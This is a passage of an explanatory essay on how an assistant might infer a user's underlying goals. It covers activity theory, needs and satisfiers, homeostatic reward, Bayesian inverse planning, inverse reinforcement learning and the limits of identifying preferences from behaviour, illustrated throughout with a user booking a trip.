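| Action | A conscious goal | Getting a room for four nights |
| Operation | The conditions in which the person pursues the goal | Setting the dates on a booking site and paying by card |

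A person's motive usually differs from their goal. Leontiev imagines a man who prepares fishing equipment because he needs food. His motive is food, but his goal is the equipment. He may never fish with it himself if others give him a share of their catch. Similarly, someone might look for a room because they want to finish a draft, though finding the room won't finish it.

Operations change with circumstances. If the booking site is down, the user telephones instead, but her goal stays the same. Many operations began as actions that the person had to think about. Learner drivers concentrate on shifting gear, but with practice they hardly notice the gears and think only about going faster.

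One action can also belong to different activities. In Leontiev's example, a person whose goal is to reach "point N" might have completely different motives for going there. Similarly, the request for a place to stay in March gives the goal of an action but not the activity it belongs to. An action can also move from one activity to another. If the user finishes her draft in February and goes away anyway, the trip has become either part of another activity or something she wants for itself.

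Leontiev thought that people are seldom aware of their motives while they are acting. They can readily give a reason, but it may leave out what actually moves them. Nisbett and Wilson later found much the same in the stocking survey. Leontiev suggested that motives nevertheless show in how an action feels. A person can succeed at an action and still feel awful, because the success is a failure in terms of their main motive. If the assistant finds the user a cottage with a perfect desk and she is disappointed, perhaps a good desk was not what she mainly wanted. Her disappointment is only a hint, though, because it could have another cause, such as the price.

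Most activities have several motives. People work for the social value of the work and also for the pay. Leontiev distinguished motives that give an activity its personal sense from motives that merely spur it on, and claimed that under socialism pay was only a spur. That claim rests more on Soviet doctrine than on evidence, but the distinction is useful. A discount that ends on Friday may get a user to book a trip without being one of her reasons for going.

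### What counts as the "object"

Activity theorists disagree about what an object is. Russian has two words for "object". Blunden explains that Leontiev used *predmet* for the result that a person imagines and desires from an activity, and *obyekt* for a thing that exists independently of the person. The *predmet* of the user's writing is the finished piece. A *predmet* is close to what philosophers mean by the object of a want.

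The Finnish researcher Yrjö Engeström uses the word "object" differently. Sannino and Engeström (2018), in *Cultural-historical activity theory*, define the object as the raw material or "problem space" that people work on and turn into outcomes, so the object of the user's writing is the unfinished draft on her laptop. Following Leontiev, they also call the object the true motive of a collective activity, so the two uses overlap. They are mostly interested in organisations, where the object can be hard to define. Doctors may agree that their work is about health and illness, yet describe it differently when asked for specifics.

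Blunden objects to both versions. He argues that Engeström gives too little weight to what people hope for, because he studies how the material changes rather than what anyone intended. In *What constitutes "an activity"?* (Blunden, 2022), he argues that objects in Leontiev's theory seem to exist ready-made outside people's activities and to control them. He calls this a theory of objects, or of social needs, rather than of activity. Blunden would define an activity by the *concept* people have of its object, which develops as they act. Someone who unexpectedly meets a bear may run, climb a tree, make a menacing gesture or shoot. All four responses aim to escape the same danger, and the choice depends on how the person conceives of the bear and what they have to hand.

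An assistant using Leontiev's definition would ask the user what she wants to have by the end of the trip. One using Engeström's would ask what she is working on. One using Blunden's would ask how she pictures the trip, and ask again later, since the picture may change as she looks at places. Blunden's definition fits an unformed goal best. Leontiev's *predmet* is enough for a user who knows what she wants, and it is much easier to ask about.

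### One need, many satisfiers

*Human Scale Development* (Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, 1989), a study of poverty and development, draws a similar distinction between needs and *satisfiers*, the means by which people meet them. Food is a satisfier of the need for subsistence. The book's other needs are protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. The user's three possible purposes fit fairly well under idleness, creation and affection.

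Max-Neef (2017) points out in *Development and human needs* that a need may require several satisfiers, and that one satisfier may serve several needs at once. A mother who feeds her baby gives it nourishment, protection and affection. A few days in the friend's spare room might give the user both company and rest. Other satisfiers meet one need at the expense of another. If the user stays up until four every night in March, she may well finish the draft, but she won't be rested.

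Max-Neef holds that the fundamental needs are few and are the same in all cultures and periods. Leontiev thought that needs change with the objects that satisfy them. He quotes Marx's remark that hunger satisfied by cooked meat eaten with a knife and fork "is a different hunger" from hunger satisfied by raw meat eaten with the hands. On Max-Neef's view, a cottage and a hotel may be two ways of meeting the same unchanging need for rest, whereas on Leontiev's, ten years of holidays in cottages may have changed the need so that a hotel no longer meets it.

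A starving person will eat almost anything, which seems to support Max-Neef's view. Leontiev argued that starvation reduces people to an animal condition and reveals nothing about ordinary human hunger. But both a starving person and an ordinary diner need nutrients, so starvation does reveal something about ordinary hunger. Much of the disagreement is about how specifically to describe a need. The need for nutrition stays the same, while the need for a proper dinner depends on what someone has learned to count as dinner. An assistant that plans meals should know about both needs.

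Human and Watkins (2022) apply the distinction to AI systems. They define a need as something necessary for a person, or another system such as an organisation, to do well or function well. A person's need for nutrition is the gap between the level required and the level they have. Bread, pizza or rice might close it, depending on the time and place. Activities, such as meeting friends, can also be satisfiers. They call for a research programme on "needs-aware" AI that would help work out which satisfiers suit which needs, but don't claim to have built such a system. They also warn that people have no agreed definition of "need" to give to a machine, and that AI systems can create needs as well as help to meet them.

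One of their suggestions is to add tests of necessity and sufficiency to the statistical methods that AI systems already use. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work they cite, devised formulas for the probability that one thing was necessary, or sufficient, for another. Even without the formulas, the two ideas help show when a substitute is possible. If the cottage would be sufficient for the user's rest but isn't necessary, something else could replace it.

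### Drive and reward

Human and Watkins's definition of a need as a gap has a mathematical counterpart in the study of animal learning. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a departure from the body's best internal state produces a *drive*, which motivates behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) combines this idea with *reinforcement learning*, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner comes to choose actions that bring reward. The paper defines primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs.

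With a single need, the definitions are short. Let *s* be the *set point*, the level at which the body functions best, and let *x* be the present level. The drive is the distance between them:

D(x) = |s − x|

The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(x before) − D(x after)

Suppose that a person's set point for water is 50 units, that she is at 35, and that each glass of water adds 10. She drinks three glasses in a row:

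| Glass | Level before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 → 45 | 15 → 5 | 10 |
| Second | 45 → 55 | 5 → 5 | 0 |
| Third | 55 → 65 | 5 → 15 | −10 |

Suppose a thirsty woman drinks three identical glasses of water. The first is worth 10 to her. The second is worth nothing because it takes her from slightly too little water to slightly too much, and the third makes her worse off. After the first glass, an assistant should record that she was thirsty rather than that she likes water.

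When a person has several needs, her state is a point in a space with one dimension for each need. Suppose drive is the straight-line distance from that point to the set point. If she lacks 3 units of food and 4 of water, the distance is 5. Bread that made up the lack of food would reduce the distance to 4, so its reward would be 1. Soup that made up both would reduce it to 0, so its reward would be 5. The soup is a satisfier that serves two needs, and its value depends on how far she is from the set point in both.

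The model also describes how an animal with a need comes to favour a particular response. In the version Keramati and Gutkin illustrate, the animal acts, the outcome changes its internal state, and the learning process compares the resulting reward with the predicted reward. The difference changes the value the animal attaches to that response. In this model, Leontiev's "meeting" happens gradually, as responses that brought the body closer to its set point gain value.

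The model also gives the right result for Wittgenstein's punch. The punch leaves the body as short of food as before, so it produces no reward, and the theory doesn't need a special rule to exclude it.

The model works for thirst because the body has a set point for water that biologists can measure independently of what anyone wants. Nobody has found a set point for friendship or for finished drafts. Someone could make one up, such as by saying that the user functions best when she visits her friend twice a year, but that number would only be a guess about what she wants.

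### Wanting without liking

What a person pursues may not be what would satisfy them. An observer might infer one from the other if animals pursue what reduces their drives, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson gave reasons to doubt this inference. Their theory, summarised in *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues, 2021), splits motivation into three separate components. *Liking* is the pleasure that something gives. *Wanting*, or "incentive salience", makes a thing attract attention and draws a person towards it. *Learning* connects things with the pleasure they have brought in the past.

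People usually, but not always, want what they like. Addiction is the best-known exception: a person may keep pursuing a drug that they no longer enjoy. Wanting and liking depend on partly different brain systems, and the systems for wanting are more numerous and easier to activate. Raising the level of the chemical dopamine in many parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, can increase wanting without matching activity in other areas.

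This challenges Baumann's link between what a rational person wants and what that person believes would satisfy them, since some people with addictions seem to want a drug while believing that it won't satisfy them. Baumann could answer that they are not being rational, or that "wanting" in the neuroscientists' sense is a pull towards something rather than a full desire. The second answer seems right, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because a pull and a desire can lead a user to click on the same things.

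Bonometti and colleagues trained a neural network on a very large set of video-game records to predict how long and how intensely people would keep playing. They focused mainly on wanting rather than liking, because wanting shows more clearly in behaviour and liking is hard to measure outside a laboratory. A network that does this well can predict who will return to a game, but it does not predict whether they will be glad they played.

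Few people looking for a cottage resemble someone with an addiction, so what they pursue is still some evidence of what they would enjoy. If a user keeps going back to photographs of a glass-walled cabin in a forest, the assistant can reasonably conclude that the cabin attracts her. But she might not enjoy staying there. How she felt after similar trips would be better evidence of that than how often she looks at the photographs.

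### When a substitute will do

Suppose the cottage by the sea that a user asked for is already booked. An assistant that knows only which cottage she asked for can tell her this or offer similar ones, but it can't know which similarities matter. The cottage next door may have the same view and number of beds but a building site behind it. If the assistant knows that she needs rest, it can reject that cottage, look for quiet places inland, or suggest a week at home with the phone off, which a search for cottages would not have found.

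The substitute may still fail if the cottage served more than one need. A week at home would let her sleep, but perhaps she also wanted to get away from her flatmate. The assistant should offer the substitute and explain what it is meant to achieve ("this one is inland, but very quiet"), so that she can point out any need it has missed.

An assistant can also describe the need too generally. If the user asks for a room near her friend, it could decide that she needs affection, which is on Max-Neef's list, and suggest an evening with her neighbours. At that level of generality, almost anything can substitute for almost anything else. Blunden makes a related complaint about Leontiev's distinction between the "objective motives" of an activity and the motives that people actually have. He points out that in the Soviet Union, the party leadership determined the objective motives. An assistant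 that decides what its user *really* needs takes a similar position on a smaller scale.

Some wants are for one particular thing, and nothing else that meets the same need will do. A user who wants to see a certain friend would not accept another equally good friend instead, and a user who wants to finish her draft would not be satisfied with a better one by someone else. Marx's remark about cooked meat explains only part of this, because a diner who insists on cooked meat will usually accept any well-cooked piece. In the homeostatic model, two drinks that change the body in the same way have the same value, so the model cannot represent a want for one of them in particular.

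The assistant can test for such a want by asking whether she would still go if her friend were away that week. If she says no, nothing could replace the friend, but most of the other arrangements could change. The trip could move to April, the room could be in a different street, and the two could even meet in a third town.

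## How can an agent work back from words and actions to a goal?

Asking the user whether she would still go if her friend were away is a direct test, but an assistant usually has other evidence before it asks anything, including the listings she opened, the words she typed and the things she left out. *Inverse planning* uses such evidence to estimate her goal. Ordinary planning searches for actions that would achieve a known goal, while inverse planning works back from actions to a goal that would make them sensible. For example, opening a listing for a remote cottage when the same page shows a flat in her friend's town makes more sense if she wants to rest than if she is going to see her friend.

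### What one click reveals

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, puts this reasoning into numbers:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the user does anything. P(action | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would take that action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant gets the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the action, by multiplying the two terms for each goal and dividing each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1.

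To fill in the likelihood, the assistant needs an assumption about how people choose. If it assumed that people always take the best option, one careless click would rule out the user's real goal for good. The usual choice is the *softmax* or Boltzmann model, in which better options are more probable but nothing is impossible:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × appeal of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × appeal) over all the available actions

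Here exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and an action's appeal is how well it serves the goal. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best option. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses these two formulas to infer the goals of characters in an animation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a planning program to calculate how much effort it would take to reach the goal after each action. An action has less appeal if the remaining effort is greater.

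Suppose a booking site shows the user a remote cottage and a city flat near her friend, and she opens the cottage's listing. The priors and appeals below are invented for illustration, and β is 1.

| Goal | Prior | Appeal of cottage and flat | Probability of opening the cottage | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.4 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.352 | 0.58 |
| Writing | 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.219 | 0.36 |
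| Seeing the friend | 0.3 | 0 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.06 |

For rest, the probability of opening the cottage is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 7.39 ÷ 8.39. Dividing each product by their total, 0.607, gives the posteriors. One click nearly rules out the friend, but rest and writing both remain plausible because a remote cottage suits either.

The assistant learns most from choices that people with different goals would make differently, so more clicks of the same kind would not help much. If the user opens another remote cottage instead of another city flat, the probability that she wants to rest rises only to 0.65, and the probability that she wants to write is still 0.34. A choice between two cottages, one with a good desk and the other with a hot tub, could be far more revealing. For someone who wants to write, the desk has an appeal of 2 and the tub 0. For someone who wants to rest, the desk has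 0 and the tub 1, and for someone visiting a friend they are equal. If the user opens the cottage with the desk after her first click, the probability of writing rises to 0.63 and that of rest falls to 0.31.

The posterior also depends on β. If the assistant thinks the user clicks fairly carelessly and sets β at 0.2, the probability of the friend goal is still 0.23 after the first click. At β = 3, it falls to about 0.001. The posterior also depends on what else she could have opened. If the site had shown her only identical remote cottages, the assistant would have learned nothing about her goal from her click.

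### Do people infer goals this way?

Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning partly as a theory of how people understand one another. According to *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed in 2009 that an inverse planning model accurately predicts the goals people attribute to others. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* adds that observers may revise their view of someone's mind after seeing a single action, and that these models can also closely match what people infer about beliefs, preferences and habits.

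The 2015 paper extends the method to people who pursue one goal on the way to another. If someone walks straight to a bakery and then straight to the station, her route is strange if the station was her only goal. But each half is efficient, and the sharp turn at the bakery suggests she meant to stop there. Behavior that seems irrational given one goal can therefore be good evidence of a second.

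A model can predict people's judgements without describing how they reach them. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) argues that in full inverse planning, an observer would have to consider every plan that might serve each goal, which is almost impossible for a person in a complicated situation. It proposes that people instead infer a likely plan directly from the actions, and then the goal from the plan. The objection matters more to psychologists than to anyone building an assistant, because a computer can consider far more plans than a person can.

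### Mistakes that are not random

The softmax model treats a person's mistakes as random slips in carrying out a sound plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that people also plan badly and pursue the wrong goal by mistake. Perhaps the user is going to see her friend but has confused two villages with the same name, so she opens a listing for a cottage a hundred miles away. The softmax model would take her click as strong evidence that she isn't travelling to see her friend, even though she clicked because she was.

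One remedy is a better model of planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people have limited planning ability and replan as they go. A dead end followed by backtracking can then be evidence of the person's goal. Their method inferred goals accurately from both failed and efficient attempts, and did better than methods built on the softmax model.

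Influences that push everyone in the same direction are harder to deal with. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers preferred the right-most of the identical stockings by almost four to one, which corresponds to a difference in appeal of about 1.4 in a softmax model with β at 1. An assistant unaware of this position effect would conclude that the right-most stockings suited the shoppers' wants much better. Similarly, if the cottage was at the top of the booking site's page, its position may explain part of its apparent appeal, and the assistant should allow for this before drawing conclusions about rest.

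### From a goal to a reward function

"She wants to write" doesn't settle how much extra she would pay for a better desk, or how much noise she would put up with to be near her friend. To represent such trade-offs, computer scientists use a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. *Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring this function from behaviour. In its Bayesian form, it applies the same rule as before to reward functions:

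P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

A simple reward function for the March trip might give a place 2 points for being quiet and 1 for having a desk, and subtract 1 for every hour's travel from the friend. A quiet cottage with no desk, an hour from the friend, would score 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. A noisy flat with a desk, next door to the friend, would also score 1, so the user would be equally happy with either. The assistant could use the same rule to score places she has never looked at.

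A single goal is a special case of a reward function, in which the reward is 1 if the goal is achieved and 0 if it is not. The general method is more informative, but the agent has to choose among far more possibilities. It can compare three goals by assigning each a probability, whereas each of the three weights in the example could take any value. Several reward functions may fit everything the user does, and in some cases no amount of further behaviour would show which one is correct.

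### Words are evidence too

People choose their words much as they choose other actions, so Bayes' rule also applies to what the user says. The likelihood is now the probability that someone with a given goal would say those words. If people who want to sleep and people who want to write are equally likely to ask for "some peace", the phrase makes a visit to the friend less probable but doesn't help the assistant tell whether the user wants to sleep or write.

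Even a plain statement can leave room for doubt. Starting from the original priors, suppose the assistant asks what the trip is for and the user says "writing". Nine in ten people who are going away to write would say so. But writing sounds respectable, so a quarter of those who want to rest and a fifth of those who are going to see a friend might also say it. With these invented figures, the probability that she wants to write rises from 0.3 to 0.63. The assistant should take her answer seriously, but it also has reason to watch what she does next.

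Nobody has a table showing how often people with each goal use each phrase, so Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, got the likelihoods from a language model. They instructed the model to play a person with a particular goal and read off the probability it gave to the user's actual words. They repeated this for every goal on the list, then applied Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal was. They preferred this to the softmax model because people can be biased and short-sighted, and may not know what they find rewarding.

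The researchers tested the inference on its own with multiple-choice questions that had five options each. Another model rephrased every option four times, giving twenty candidate goals, and the researchers checked whether the method matched the original wording of the correct option to one of its own rephrasings. It did so 94.4 per cent of the time with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and 88.3 per cent with a much larger one. But matching a sentence to its paraphrase is much easier than working out why someone wants a cottage. The method also inherits the language model's assumptions about how people talk, which may not fit a user who is shy, blunt or writing in a third language.

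### What the user leaves unsaid

The user asked for a place to stay without naming a town. Someone visiting a friend would normally name one, so the omission is evidence that she isn't visiting a friend. Suppose that only a fifth of people visiting a friend would leave the town out, and that all other users would leave it out. Before she has clicked on anything, the omission lowers the probability that she is visiting a friend from 0.3 to about 0.08.

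But people also leave things out because they seem too obvious to mention. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, gives the example of a tourist who asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. He expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which he wants to see, but he doesn't mention this because he thinks every route goes that way. The assistant knows about the metro and sends him on it, so he misses both the river and the city centre.

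The same could happen in March. The user may think the only way to the coast is through her friend's town, where she plans to stop for lunch, so she asks only for a cottage by the sea. The assistant finds her a direct bus. If nine in ten people with her plans and her beliefs about the route would also have left out the town, the assistant should lower its probability that she wants to see her friend only from 0.3 to 0.28. How much the assistant can learn from an omission depends on what the user believes is possible, as well as on what she wants.

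Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. Their method looks for hidden goals among the states that are bottlenecks on the user's picture of the world but may not be on the assistant's:

1. The assistant considers a range of beliefs that the user might have about which routes are possible.
2. For each set of beliefs, it finds the bottlenecks by penalising a state heavily and checking whether any worthwhile route avoids it.
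3. It treats all these bottlenecks as things the user might want along the way, and looks for a plan that includes as many as possible.
4. If no plan can include them all, it asks about the ones it cannot fit in, starting with those it cannot reach at all.

If a single plan includes every candidate, the assistant doesn't need to ask anything. In three of the four kinds of simulated 64-square grid, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In the fourth kind, it saved no questions.

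The researchers then showed 54 people two robots. One asked a single targeted question, while the other asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and 5 in an office. About 68 per cent said they would buy the robot that asked one question. This is only weak support for the theory of bottlenecks in particular, because people are unlikely to enjoy answering 22 questions anyway. The method also assumes that users can recognise their hidden goals when asked, yet only 68 per cent of participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task, and nearly everyone got the questions about loading coffee beans wrong. The researchers take such errors as a sign that people and robots picture the task differently. The method treats every answer as correct, but an assistant would do better to consider how likely a user with a given goal is to give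 each answer, as it would with anything else the user says.

### When there is no list of goals

The worked example began with three goals, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list. If the user is going away for a funeral, the assistant will still report that she probably wants to rest. More clicks can't correct this, because a missing goal in effect has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood leaves it at zero.

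Designers used to write the list of possible goals themselves, but language models can now suggest goals during the conversation. To decide when more are needed, the 2024 method of Ma and colleagues starts its list with a single entry, "Unspecified", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. If that entry explains the user's words better than any real goal does, the list is missing something, and the model proposes additions. This would happen if a user asked for "something refreshing" when the list contained only cocoa and noodles.

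A later paper, *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), describes the problem more formally. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Designers usually fix the possible goals in advance, but in the open-universe version the person has a changing collection of goals. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to vanilla cake for twelve, and add "don't buy dairy" when the assistant asks if there is anything else. This version suits a user with an unformed goal better than the worked example did, because her goals can change as she talks.

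A system called GOOD proposes sets of goals, discards unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In one version, a language model repeatedly compares two sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The system acts on a set once that set has won these comparisons consistently enough. This method is less rigorous than applying Bayes' rule, because the model judges the goals directly instead of estimating how likely the user's words would be under each one.

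The researchers tested GOOD on ten grocery shoppers and four owners of a household robot, all played by a language model working from a written profile. Human raters gave the groceries an average of 75 per cent with pairwise comparison and 65 per cent when the assistant just read the whole conversation. The figures for the robot were 63 and 44 per cent. A language model judge found a much bigger difference for the robot, 76 against 29, which is a reason to prefer the human ratings. Keeping an explicit list of goals seems to help, but it made the system slower, and the simulated shoppers' preferences were written out before they began.

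Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, tried a similar idea with real people, who used a joystick to steer a robot arm. Their method is a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of guesses with a weight on each and regularly replaces the set. It works like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and suggests goals many times over, such as opening the oven. The system drops suggestions that come up only once.
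2. For each goal, the system works out how the arm would move to achieve it.
3. It compares these movements with the person's joystick movements and gives more weight to the goals that match, using an exponential formula with a parameter β much like the softmax model's.
4. When one goal's weight passes 0.8, the arm starts to help gently, and the person can still override it.
5. If the person's movements fit none of the goals, the system hands back full control. Meanwhile the language model suggests new goals in the light of what has happened.

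No weight may exceed 0.95, so the system can always revise its guess. In a study with 12 participants, people completed the tasks about as often and as quickly as they did without help, but spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred this method to steering without help and to two other assistants. Participants complained that one of those assistants kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. The study was small and its participants were mostly young people on a university campus, but the complaint deserves attention because a person steering an arm notices a wrong guess immediately.

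### The cost of helping too early

An assistant may help too late if it waits until it is certain of a person's goal, and may create work if it acts on its first guess. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a simulated household helper that looks for something useful to do before it knows the whole goal. A neural network proposes goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each one. If the person does something else, the helper discards that goal. It then looks for a smaller task that would save time under many of the remaining goals, and weighs the expected saving against the effort and disturbance involved. In one example, after someone picks up two forks, the helper can infer that they will need two plates but not which table they are laying, so it hands them the plates. The system did better than all the alternatives the researchers tried. Earlier helpers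 that didn't account for uncertainty about the goal sometimes undid work that the person had already finished.

Checking every goal with a planner is slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to produce the probabilities in one step, without anyone having to label people's true goals. During training, the model lists several goals with a probability *q* for each, and a planner or another language model estimates how well each goal explains the person's actions. The score is:

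score = sum of q × log[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] − sum of q × log q

The first part rewards goals that are plausible and explain the actions. The second part, the *entropy*, rewards the model for spreading probability across several goals. With the three goals fixed as in the cottage example, the posterior of 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06 scores −0.50, the highest score possible. Complete certainty that the goal is rest scores −1.04, and an even split scores −0.87. Without the entropy term, complete certainty about rest would score best, so training would push the model to settle on one goal too early.

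The experiments bear this out. Zhang and colleagues used the same household tasks as Puig and colleagues, and measured how much faster a simulated person finished with help:

| Source of the goal estimates | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small language model, before training | 2.3% |
| The same model after *MindZero* training | 19.1% |
| Trained without the entropy term | 5.2% |
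| Trained to keep only one goal in mind | 10.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, one of Google's models | 17.7% |

Helping with random goals was worse than not helping. In a simpler game, the person had to bring two coloured blocks together. Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced no speed-up in this game, because their guesses kept changing and the helper turned back and forth without picking anything up. *MindZero* produced speed-ups of 23 and 24.5 per cent. The researchers ran the big models without their slower reasoning modes. Those modes might have done better if the helper had been able to wait.

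Twelve people then took the simulated person's place in the household tasks. They finished 19.7 per cent faster with *MindZero*, 23.4 per cent faster with Gemini-3-Flash and 2.6 per cent faster with the untrained small model. The difference between *MindZero* and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Everyone had set tasks, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with someone who was still deciding what to do.

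In *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that could also talk to the user. The user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, had traits such as being very thirsty or having no sweet tooth, and chose snacks to match. When the user chose two snacks out of ten, there were 45 possible combinations. The user could give hints ("something crunchy") and confirm correct guesses, but would not volunteer the list. Once the user had confirmed juice, for example, the assistant could infer something about the user's traits, and so which of the remaining snacks were likely. The user kept the same traits for three rounds, though the snacks could vary.

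The assistant got the maximum score in nearly every round, and did much worse when the researchers removed the part that inferred desires. But the same model, GPT-4o, both gave the hints and interpreted them, which probably made them easier to interpret. One of the mistakes the paper attributes to a rival system was fetching an apple for a user who wanted something "crunchy or refreshing". The user had meant crisps and juice, but an apple is also crunchy and refreshing, so a real assistant could hardly have ruled it out.

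In this study, each correct snack earned twice as much as a wrong one lost, so a guess was worth making whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A mistake matters more when the user can't cancel a booking. If the wrong cottage would harm her twice as much as the right one would benefit her, the assistant should be more than two-thirds sure before it books. After her first click it is only 58 per cent sure that she wants to rest, so it should not book a place that would suit only rest. It can safely list quiet cottages with good desks, which would be useful whether she wants to rest or to write.

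## How much about a motive can behaviour settle?

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants after one click could watch her make a thousand more choices, which would answer some questions about her but not others. An answer is *identifiable* from a given kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would single it out. Her motive is identifiable from behaviour if an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation could work out what moved her.

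Some of what behaviour can't settle is harmless. If a user prefers a cottage worth 2 points to a flat worth 1, she would also prefer it at 4 to 2, or at 12 to 11, so her choices can't show which numbers are right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious case. Suppose she travels to the cottage through a market town, and a reward counts for 0.9 as much with each step of delay. One reward function ignores the town. Another gives her 90 points for arriving there and takes away 100 at the next step, when she leaves. Passing through the town then adds 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so both functions predict the same journey.

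Other gaps do matter, and new situations can fill them. For instance, if every quiet place she has seen also had a desk, the assistant could offer her a noisy flat with a desk. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the observed environments differ in the right way, what an observer learns from them will carry over to a new one, even if the reward function is still not fully determined.

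### The same behaviour from opposite wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a gap that new situations cannot fill. They start by giving the observer the person's complete *policy*, meaning what she would do in every situation, so that there is nothing left to learn by watching her. They then divide the source of the policy into two parts. The reward function *R* describes what she wants. The *planner* *p* turns *R* into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and carelessness. A pair fits her if

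p(R) = π

where π is her policy. The observer knows π and has to find both *p* and *R*, which is one equation with two unknowns.

Suppose the user always picks a place with a desk, except late at night, when she takes whatever is at the top of the page. At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best place, but takes the top listing late at night | 1 for a desk, 0 for none | She wants to write, and gets tired |
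| Always picks the best | 1 for whatever she picks, 0 for the rest | She wants exactly what she chooses, even at midnight |
| Always picks the worst | −1 for whatever she picks, 0 for the rest | She dislikes everything she chooses |
| Does the same things whatever she wants | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the worst place, but takes the top listing late at night | −1 for a desk, 0 for none | She hates desks and is hopeless at avoiding them |

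The trick in the last row works on any pair of planner and reward function. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. In the softmax model, someone who wants to rest, with appeals of 2 and 0 and β at 1, opens the remote cottage 88 per cent of the time. The figure is the same with appeals of −2 and 0 and β at −1. The assistant avoided this problem earlier only by taking β to be positive. In doing so, it assumed that people tend to choose what they want, which it did not learn from her clicks.

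The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue that it picks the wrong pairs:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. That takes one short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
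2. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs in the middle three rows ("give 1 point for doing what the policy does"). These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A reasonable pair has to contain more, such as which of the person's many choices are mistakes and how strong each bias is. It is probably more complex than the absurd ones.
4. Reversing a reasonable pair adds only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't tell what she wants from its opposite.

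A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could contrive a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest. The argument assumes that nobody has done this. Step 3 is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how long people have tried and failed to define rationality. But step 4 does not depend on step 3, and step 4 is enough to show that simplicity alone won't reveal what she wants.

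In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then presses a different button. Even though we know its whole program, we can't tell whether the switch overrode what the machine wanted, released it from a constraint, or changed what it wanted. The March trip could raise the same problem. If the user is looking at writing cottages, takes a call from her friend, and starts looking in the friend's town, the call may have pressured her, freed her from a sense of duty, or changed her mind, and all three explanations predict the same searches.

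One reader objected that a single ordinary action rules out the absurd pairs. The reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm, and argued that this hardly suggests a person who always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, and many of them are simpler than the right one. The objection also relies on the reader's prior belief that people generally don't want to stab themselves.

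Armstrong and Mindermann would accept beliefs of this kind as the solution. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. The mathematics applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely. An assistant that started with the same assumptions could rule out the woman who hates desks, as any of her friends would.

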